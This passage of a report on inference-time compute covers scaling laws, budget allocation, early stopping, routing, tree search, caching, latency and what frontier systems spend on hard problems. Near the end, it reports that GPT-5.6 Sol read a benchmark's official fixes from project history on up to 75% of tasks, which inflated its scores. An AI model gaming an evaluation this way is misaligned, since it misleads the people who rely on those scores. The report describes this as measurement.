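Liu and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model used 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations and the 405-billion-parameter model used 4.25 × 10¹⁷. The first figure probably leaves out the verifier. At two operations per parameter per token, it corresponds to about 50 million tokens, or 100,000 for each of the 500 MATH problems, which is roughly what 256 ordinary solutions would take. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier read all of this text once, the total would be about 10¹⁸ operations, more than twice the larger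 model's.

The last row of the table shows a third option. Using one chain per question, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 samples of a stronger model's reasoning did slightly better on MATH than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with search, and far better on AIME. The developer does that training once, whereas search uses extra compute on every question.

With reasoning models, long chains have since become the usual way to use inference compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models on five benchmarks, including GSM8K, AIME 2025 and GPQA. It plotted accuracy against estimated operations per question to find the frontier, the models that no other model beats on both measures. With long reasoning, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched the accuracy of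 models with more than 30 billion while using less compute.

Mixture-of-experts models did best. They have many parameters but use only some of them for each token, so they can write long chains of reasoning with relatively little compute. For every model type, accuracy levelled off past some amount of compute. This happened below 10¹⁶ operations per question on GSM8K and MATH, and at much higher amounts on the harder sets. In 97% of the models, wrong answers took more compute than right ones.

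Prucs and colleagues also count the compute used for attention, which the simple rule of 2N operations per token ignores. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so this compute grows with the square of the chain's length. By their formula, a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs about 16% extra compute for attention in a chain of 10,000 tokens. In a chain of 100,000 tokens, attention takes more compute than everything else combined. A small model therefore loses part of its compute advantage when it makes up for its size with one very long chain, but not when it writes many short ones.

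### When the small model costs more

Small models sometimes use so many tokens that they need more computation than large ones. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. The Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved 21.5% of them and wrote 116,200 tokens per problem on average. The largest model in the family solved 67.5% with 26,200 tokens per problem. It has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so it needed less than half as many operations per problem as the smaller model.

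Du and colleagues deliberately picked problems on which token use varies a lot between models, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. A larger model also came out ahead of a small one that used chain of thought in an energy measurement covered in a later section.

Their results also allow a rough comparison between paying for a better model and paying for more reasoning. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 solved 82% of the problems for $9.50 in output tokens, while GPT-5.5, which cost twice as much per token, solved 86% for $28.20. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 solved 90% for $79.60. Switching to the better model therefore added four points for an extra $18.70, and increasing its reasoning effort added another four for an extra $51.40. The last points on a benchmark tend to be the hardest, so the order of the two steps may explain part of the difference in cost.

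Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the older exchange rates against recent models. To reach 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million inference tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's range of 10 to 100. The data compare different models released at different times, so training compute is not the only difference between them.

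A cleaner comparison uses two models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token.

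### Training a model that will answer many times

These comparisons all take the models as given, but a developer who expects to draw many samples could train a different model. The usual guideline, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. This gives the best model for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run it. Developers who expect heavy use therefore often "overtrain" a smaller model, training it on much more text than the guideline suggests.

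Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated sampling to the calculation. They predict a model's loss, a measure of its error where lower is better, as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, k the number of samples per question, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. They minimise this with 6ND limited by the training budget and 2Nk by the inference budget. A smaller N leaves room for a larger D and a larger k, and the best N turns out to be far smaller than the guideline recommends.

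The researchers tested the prediction by training 21 overtrained models and comparing them with 85 existing ones. On LAMBADA, a passage-completion task, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and the best conventional one had 455 million. Under the same two budgets, the small model could train on about 115 billion tokens and draw 27 samples per question, while the large one could train on about 9 billion tokens and draw two samples. The small model solved 49.9% of the questions and the large one solved 27.3%. Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, and still scored higher on the three tasks used to test further training.

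These scores measure coverage, so they equal accuracy only if a verifier can always pick out the right answer. With a weak verifier, the advantage of 27 samples over two would shrink. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks both scores were close to zero, for example 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. Roberts and colleagues plan to test larger models.

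Developers already overtrain heavily to lower the cost of using their models. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites Qwen2-0.5B, which trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the guideline for its size. The supply of useful text limits how much further developers can overtrain, especially with larger models, which need far more text to reach the same ratio.

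## How can the cost be cut without losing accuracy?

A system can use less compute by giving each question only as much as it needs, searching fewer partial solutions, or reusing work it has already done. Reusing work leaves the answers unchanged. The other methods depend on a prediction, such as how hard a question is or whether a chain of thought has finished, and they lose accuracy when the prediction is wrong.

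### Dividing a budget among questions

Suppose a model has 30 attempts to share among three questions, and a single attempt solves them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. By the coverage formula, each extra attempt on a question adds less coverage than the one before, so the best plan gives each attempt to the question where it adds the most.

| Rule | Attempts on each question | Expected number solved |
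|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10, 10, 10 | 1.66 |
| Harder questions get more, in proportion to 1 − p | 6, 11, 13 | 1.68 |
| Best allocation | 6, 24, 0 | 1.90 |

The best plan gives the hardest question no attempts, because even the first would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that, in general, the ideal number of attempts rises and then falls as questions get harder. This result has long been known in the theory of searching for lost objects, but at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed give the hardest questions the most attempts.

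Bae measured this cost using stored samples, mostly from Brown and colleagues, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. The best published rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The last column shows how much of the possible gain this rule achieved over giving every problem the same number of attempts, even though it used each problem's true success rate.

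| Problems and model | Average success per attempt | Possible gain | Share achieved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

Giving harder questions more compute works well when the model can solve most of them within the budget, but helps very little when it can't. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern on MATH. With an average budget of 1.5, the ideal allocation gave 10% to 15% of the questions at difficulty levels 3 and 4 a budget of four or eight, and almost all the level 2 questions a budget of one.

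When a program can check answers, the system can drop each question once it is solved and keep cycling through the rest. This is hard to improve on without outside information. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) compared it with a method that had Gemini 3 Flash estimate each question's difficulty. With about the same number of tokens, dropping solved questions covered 92.4% of the problems, and the method using difficulty estimates covered 92.2%.

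Past results on the same problems are much more useful than another model's difficulty ratings for deciding which problem to try next. Bae ranked unsolved problems by a related model's success rates and lowered the estimate for a problem after each failure. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27% for the same number of attempts. The gain shrank as Bae added noise to the past results, and it vanished once their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Difficulty ratings by Gemini and Claude had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates, and added at most 1.7 percentage points. The gain from past results also nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. The method suits benchmarks and reinforcement learning, where a developer runs the same problems many times, but a chatbot usually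 has no past results for a new question.

### Choosing a method for each question

A system can also vary the method. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each mathematics problem, writes a short plan, and chooses its tools (such as a numerical check) and a form of search. It does this ten times per problem, and a process reward model picks the final answer.

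| Problems | Model | One direct answer | Ten direct answers, best chosen | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 44.6% | 65.4% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 72.0% | 81.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The gains on MATH were large, but they were smaller at its hardest level, where the process reward model was less reliable. On AIME, the adaptive method solved only two more of the 30 problems than a single direct attempt at each did.

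However, the paper's own tests of fixed settings cast doubt on the savings. To show that its method is efficient, the paper cites a fixed setting that also reached 81.4% on MATH with Qwen but took 131 trillion operations per problem. In the same tests, a much simpler setting, five ordinary chains of thought with the same verifier, reached 81.4% with 5.9 trillion. Adapting the method may still help someone who does not know in advance which fixed setting works, but on this evidence it did not beat the good fixed setting that used the least compute.

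### Stopping a vote early

Self-consistency usually samples a fixed number of chains. If the first nine of 16 chains agree, the other seven cannot change the majority answer, so sampling can stop. Most stopping rules end sampling sooner, once the leading answer is very likely to win.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence in each sample to update a probability for each candidate answer, and stops sampling when one answer's probability is high enough. Across five benchmarks, this cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. An older rule, Adaptive-Consistency (2023), used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with an accuracy loss of less than 0.1%, according to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025).

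These methods offer some of the best savings for the accuracy lost, but strong models need self-consistency less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* points out that a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 in one pass needs only one sample for most problems. Early stopping also cannot correct a wrong majority. Customers who buy the method as a service also have to trust the provider's sample count. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one look necessary under the stopping rule.

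### Stopping a chain of thought early

Deciding when to stop a single chain is harder because there is no vote to monitor. Most methods pause at certain points, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and have the model start a trial answer. If that answer looks settled, the system stops. Otherwise it discards the answer and lets the reasoning continue. Stopping at the right time would save tokens and could also prevent the harmful overthinking that Caldarella and colleagues measured.

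Stopping a chain of reasoning when several trial answers in a row agree can greatly reduce accuracy. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this rule on 1,500 chains that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for MATH-500. In 1,477 of them, three trial answers in a row agreed at some point. The agreed answer was right only 50.5% of the time, while the finished chains were right 90.7% of the time. On one problem, the model gave 37 in ten consecutive trials before reaching the right answer, 46.

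The trial answers agree because they are all based on the same unfinished reasoning, unlike the independent chains in self-consistency. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule on two models and three benchmarks, and none met the targets they had set in advance for accuracy loss and token savings. At a 28% token saving, the best version lost 6.0 points of accuracy. DEER, which instead measures the model's confidence in a trial answer when a line of reasoning ends, lost 0.5 points at the same saving.

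*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) introduced PUMA, which stops the reasoning once successive steps repeat each other. The paper reports that PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average across five models and five benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy.

A wider test was less encouraging. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on the stored reasoning of five models across eight benchmarks, and included the trial answers in the token counts. The table gives accuracy for two of the models. The oracle, which needs to know the right answer, uses the smallest of 12 reasoning budgets that produces it.

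| Method | gpt-oss-20b, mathematics and science | Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics and science | gpt-oss-20b, coding | Qwen3.5-9B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 82.1% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4% | 84.1% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 74.0% | 52.8% | 44.5% |
| Oracle | 89.4% | 89.1% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Statistical Early Exit, which monitors the model's uncertainty, kept the accuracy but saved few tokens. DEER saved more but usually lost accuracy. PUMA was also less accurate than full reasoning, scoring 79.9% on mathematics and 78.4% on science, though Nguyen and colleagues used its original trained component without adapting it to the new models. DEER did much better in Mo and colleagues' test, possibly because they had tuned its settings on similar problems. Users probably have to tune any of these methods for each model and task.

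Code is especially hard to stop early because the first 20 tokens of a program are mostly imports and function names, which give little evidence of whether the solution is right. A longer trial uses more compute. No method was consistently best across models and tasks.

### Sending easy questions to cheaper models

A router is a program that chooses a model for each question. Ideally, it picks the cheapest one expected to answer correctly, according to *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026).

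Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of questions at 10 cents each, and a cheap one is right on 70% at 1 cent. A perfect router would send the cheap model only the 70% it can answer, and would get at least 90% right at an average of 3.7 cents. A router that flipped a coin would get 80% right at 5.5 cents. A real router is worth using only if it is more accurate than random routing at the same average cost. If it is compared only with the strong model, savings that random routing would also achieve can be mistaken for skill. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) compares six commercial routers with this random baseline in 14 settings and concludes that such routers are often misguided.

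*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews the results of RouteLLM, a router trained on people's preferences between answers. At a setting meant to recover half the quality gap between a weak model and GPT-4, it cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench, a test of conversation, while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87% of GPT-4's score. The router also worked with new pairs of models without retraining, but less well when the gap between them followed a different pattern from the one in training.

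The same choice exists within a single model that can answer with or without long reasoning. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) switch between the two modes using data the model has already computed while reading the question. This cut the number of tokens generated by a factor of up to 5.7, with minimal loss of accuracy.

Every router has to estimate difficulty before it sees an answer. Bae's results suggest that it is easier to predict how hard a question is for a strong model than for a weak one. Difficulty ratings by Gemini and Claude had a correlation of about 0.8 with the success rates of Llama-3-70B, twice as high as for the Pythia models. A router that decides what a small model can handle therefore has the harder prediction to make.

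### Searching fewer states

Besides using Budget-Guided MCTS or raters that need less compute, both covered earlier, a search can skip the ratings, which account for most of the model calls in Tree of Thoughts. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) instead uses the language model's own token probabilities to decide which state to expand next.

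The method adapts Levin tree search, an algorithm from 2018. Each state s gets the cost

cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is its depth in steps and π(s) is the probability of the whole path to it, the product of the probabilities of its steps. The search always expands the state with the lowest cost. Suppose the model gives two first steps probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, which cost 1/0.51 = 1.96 and 1/0.49 = 2.04. The search expands the first. If that leads to two second steps at 0.5 each, they cost 2/(0.51 × 0.5) = 7.8, so the search switches to the other branch. A depth-first search would stay in the first branch, and might finish there with a wrong answer.

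This ordering gives a guarantee. If H′ is the set of finished states in the sampled tree, the number of states N that the search expands before it reaches one of them satisfies

N ≤ min over s in H′ of g(s) / π(s)

To see why, let c be the right-hand side. The search expands only states whose cost is at most c, so each one's depth is at most c times its probability. The probabilities at the ends of the explored branches add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most c. Every expanded state lies on at least one of these branches, so the search expands at most c states. If the model samples at most b next steps from each state, the search generates at most b × c steps.

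If the best finished state is four steps deep and the model gives each step on the path to it a probability of 0.8, then c = 4/0.8⁴ ≈ 9.8, and with b = 3 the search writes at most 29 steps. If each probability is 0.5 instead, c is 64. At a depth of eight steps, c is 48 with probabilities of 0.8 and 2,048 with probabilities of 0.5, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth.

The guarantee covers only reaching a finished state, which may be wrong, and it applies only to states the model sampled. The bound can also be very loose, because a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token step with a probability of 0.9 per token has a probability of only 0.12, and for four such steps the bound is about 18,000.

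Pendurkar and Sharon compared the method with guided depth-first search using Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They set each budget just high enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every question, counted each rating as an extra step, and returned the first finished answer. PrOntoQA is a set of logic questions that need several deductions.

| Task | Model | Depth-first search | Levin tree search |
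|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0% | 70.4% |
| PrOntoQA | Qwen2 7B | 12.8% | 21.6% |
| Blocks World, 4 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 28.6% |
| Blocks World, 12 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Sorting five numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search matched or beat depth-first search in all 28 combinations of task and model. In a separate test that increased a 3-billion-parameter model's budget, depth-first search was slightly ahead at one intermediate budget. Beam search did about as well on the easiest puzzles and fell behind on harder ones.

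The study did not compare the search with independent samples at the same budget, a baseline that beat many of the tree searches discussed earlier in this report. It also left out the Game of 24, because more than 40% of the steps that the smallest model proposed were invalid. Levin tree search reduces the compute that tree search needs on these tasks, but another method may get the answer with even less.

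### Reusing shared text

When a model reads a token, its attention layers compute sets of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so a server can store them in a KV cache and reuse them for any request that begins with the same text.

*TyphoonMLA* (2025) notes that branches share a lot of text in both Tree of Thoughts and self-consistency. A server can process the shared text once and reuse the results. For example, a 100-token question might have three first steps, each followed by three second steps, with every step 15 tokens long. The tree has nine paths of 130 tokens each, so a server that processed each path from the beginning would handle 1,170 tokens. With shared text counted once, the tree contains only 280 tokens (100 for the question, 45 for the first steps and 135 for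 the second), so reuse avoids 76% of the work.

*SGLang* (2023) automates the reuse of stored values with a radix tree, in which requests that begin with the same text share one path and split where their text differs. The server finds the longest stored match for the start of each new request and computes only the rest. It keeps the stored values after a request ends, so a search that returns to an earlier state can continue without recomputing them.

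Exact reuse of cached input doesn't change what the model computes, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it lowers only the cost of input. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the tokens that Tree of Thoughts used on each crossword would cost $2.06. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the cost would fall to $1.27, of which $1.09 is for output.

Reuse also stops at the first token that differs, as *Context Language Models* (2026) explains, so successive prompts can share their instructions if those come first, but share nothing if they open with the current state of the puzzle. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) tested requests that contained the same documents after different opening text. Ordinary caching found 3.3% of the tokens in a 30-gigabyte cache and 17.9% in a one-terabyte cache. Their system, which reuses stored passages wherever they appear, found 63.9% with 30 gigabytes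 and began answering sooner. This kind of reuse is approximate, though, and it had clear weaknesses on questions that required combining several documents.

Memory is the other limit, because a search has to keep the cached values for every branch it might return to. *ArborKV* (2026) keeps the values for the active branch and its ancestors, removes many of those for inactive branches, and recomputes them if the search returns there. On Tree of Thoughts tasks, this cut peak cache memory to as little as about a quarter, with nearly the same accuracy.

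### Waiting time

The setting that uses the fewest tokens is often not the fastest. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain with a majority vote over parallel chains, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. Both reached 83.3% accuracy. The vote used nearly nine times as many tokens (about 21,600 versus 2,500) but finished 1.6 times as fast.

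Running 16 chains of reasoning in parallel can take almost no longer than running one. For every token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic, and chains that run together can share each load. Going from one chain to 16 raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by nearly 10 points with almost no extra delay. By 64 chains, further improvement was small and the delay had begun to grow.

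Speculative decoding uses the same spare capacity to speed up a single chain. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, without reducing output quality. In this study it made QwQ-32B up to 1.64 times faster. With the best mix of both techniques, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 82.3% on MATH-500 within a minute. Models that gain most from long reasoning did better with more drafting, while those that gain little did better with more chains.

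The extra chains add almost no cost only if the chip would otherwise sit idle. A busy server could use that capacity for other customers' requests, and a customer who pays by the token still pays for nine times as many tokens.

Adding GPUs does not always help. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) split a 14-billion-parameter model across four GPUs. It ran only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token took more than twice as much GPU time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran slower on several GPUs than on one.

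In a tree search such as beam search with a process reward model, every candidate has to finish its current step before the verifier scores any of them, so candidates with short steps wait for the one with the longest (*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, 2026). Independent chains avoid this delay, and a system can also drop the weak ones early. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) identifies them from the model's internal activity as each chain develops. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 70% accuracy on a set of competition problems in about 40% of the time that self-consistency took to reach 65%.

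## What do the strongest AI systems spend on hard problems?

The strongest AI systems can answer a PhD-level science question for a small fraction of a cent, while Anthropic has reported using about $100,000 worth of computation on one research problem. Companies usually publish the result and sometimes the price, but seldom the number of tokens, samples or failed attempts, so outsiders have to estimate much of the cost.

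### How products use search

Most products rely on sequential search, in which a reasoning model writes a long hidden chain of thought, and let the customer choose an effort level. These levels have similar names but work differently across models. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions, whereas Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with an adjustable effort value and a penalty for each token. These methods mostly control length, and none guarantees that a higher setting will do better on a particular question.

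A parallel-thinking mode runs several chains on the same question and combines them into one answer. It resembles self-consistency or best-of-N, except that the provider chooses how many chains to run and how to combine them.

An agent is a model that works on a whole job, such as fixing a bug, over many calls, and can run commands and read the results between them. Each call includes the history of the job so far, so the total input grows faster than the number of calls. If every call adds *a* tokens to the history, the model reads about *a* × *n*²/2 tokens over *n* calls.

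Measurements by Sun and colleagues fit this formula well. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and compared costs on the tasks it solved at every effort setting. Between low and extra-high effort, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, which by the formula should multiply the input by about 3.7. Input charges rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, and the total cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

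Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

### What companies disclose

Many developers of closed models, whose parameters are private, do not show the raw chain of thought. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that these developers have a smaller model write a summary instead, to stop competitors from training on the original. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens, so the billed total is the best available measure of how much a model wrote.

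Nous Research measured how many visible characters models produced per billed token. Open models produced 3 to 3.4, which is normal for text. Gemini models produced about one, and OpenAI's models and the newer Claude models about 0.3, so most of their reasoning was invisible. Some providers also report reasoning tokens separately, but Nous Research found these counts unreliable because some covered only the summary and others exceeded the total for the whole response.

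In tests from 2025, open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many billed tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple factual questions. On one competition problem, DeepSeek's R1-0528 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens, compared with 268 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The closed models had been using fewer tokens with each version.

Even with an accurate bill, customers can't tell whether they needed the reasoning they paid for. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't tell even afterwards how much work was necessary. They want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls.

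### OpenAI's o3 at two compute levels

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how much compute a leading system used. ARC Prize is a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that are easy for most people and hard for language models. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 on the same benchmark, with either 6 or 1,024 samples per task.

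| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $167 | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 | not given |

On the semi-private tasks, o3 scored 11.8 points higher with about 170 times as much compute. Each task it solved on the smaller budget cost about $35, and each additional task it solved on the larger budget cost about $38,000. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks.

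ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps with a second model as the evaluator, much as Monte Carlo tree search does. The token counts also fit a simpler explanation, that o3 ran many separate chains and then chose among the answers, since each sample on the semi-private tasks used about 56,000 tokens at both compute levels.

The dollar figures are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them twice for the same runs. It first estimated that the smaller budget cost about $20 per task. In March 2025, it switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate tenfold to $200 (Ord, 2025). In December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the $26 in the table. The $167 in the third row still appears to be based on the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, those tasks would cost about $22 each.

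Customers never had access to the system that scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium.

The released o3 and the smaller o4-mini both scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. By November 2025, the best entry in a public competition had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That is less than a hundredth of what o3's smaller budget cost per task on ARC-AGI-1. But the competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the $0.20 covers only running the winner, not the compute used for developing it or for the other entries.

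### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

The o3 results look more impressive on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. Ord criticises such charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight rising line on this kind of chart means that each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last. In ARC Prize's test, each tenfold increase in compute added about 5.3 points. If that trend continued, going from 87.5% to about 93% would cost about $45,000 per task, but the curve would probably flatten before then.

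OpenAI introduced its earlier model o1 with a chart of this kind that had no numbers on the cost axis. Ord points out that plain repeated sampling produces similar lines, as in Brown and colleagues' coverage results, so a straight line cannot show whether a new system is better than brute force. Ord guessed that o1 was better, but thought the published data gave little evidence for it.

ARC Prize also never tested o3 and o1 at the same cost, which makes their scores harder to compare. The smaller o3 budget used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and the larger budget used more than 1,000 times as much. Some of the improvement would have come from compute alone, and some from training on the benchmark's tasks.

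Ord recommends plotting each system over a range of costs that overlaps with the older system's, beside curves for brute force and for people. A real advance would appear as a steeper line or a higher ceiling, whereas shifting the whole line left only makes the same results cheaper by a constant factor. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips useless branches in game-playing programs, gives a steeper line because it halves the exponent in the computation required.

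Higher costs do not always mean worse value, though. An agent that does a week's work will normally cost more than one that does an hour's work, so the fair comparison is with what a person would charge for the same job. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* describes a later essay in which Ord argues that agents can do increasingly long tasks, but that the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing faster than their length.

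### What higher effort buys in 2026

Higher effort usually adds less to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence. Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Grok 4.3's score fell from 93.1% to 92.9%.

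Raising effort to the maximum does not always improve accuracy. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench, which were 44.4% at extra-high effort and 43.3% at max, a difference that could be noise. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found declines at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on a coding test. In every model family it examined, the gain in accuracy per extra token shrank quickly beyond a moderate setting.

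Better models also cost more per task. At maximum effort, moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to Terra added roughly four points on a general intelligence index, as did moving from Terra to Sol. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, the first move multiplied the cost per task by 2.6 and the second by 1.9.

Some of the gain from higher effort came from looking up answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro left each project's history in place, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models they tested scored lower at their highest settings after these changes.

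They also tested a way to save money called naïve laddering. The system tries each task at the lowest effort, checks the result, and retries at the highest effort only if the check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, the typical saving was 25.3% on the AIME mathematics problems, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. The results for three of the models on Terminal-Bench were as follows.

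| Model | Solved at top effort | Solved with laddering | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

GPT-5.6 Terra also solved more tasks at a lower cost, while the other four models solved more at a higher cost. The higher success rates are expected because laddering keeps every success from the first attempt and adds a second. The savings are more informative, but they depend on a reliable check. Models that had to choose their own effort level from the task description, without a check, did no better overall than random choice.

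Price is also only part of the cost to someone who has to wait. Sun and colleagues add the value of the user's time:

full cost = price + w × N / (3,600 × r)

Here w is the average US hourly wage of $33.54, N is the number of tokens the model writes, and r is its speed in tokens per second. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds, worth $0.93 at this wage. The tokens would cost $0.50 at GPT-6 Astra's rate. With GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, laddering cost 4.8% less than extra-high effort by price alone and 19.5% less with waiting time included. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is doubtful for agents that run in the background.

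### Large runs on single problems

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, the total was about 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running for a century.

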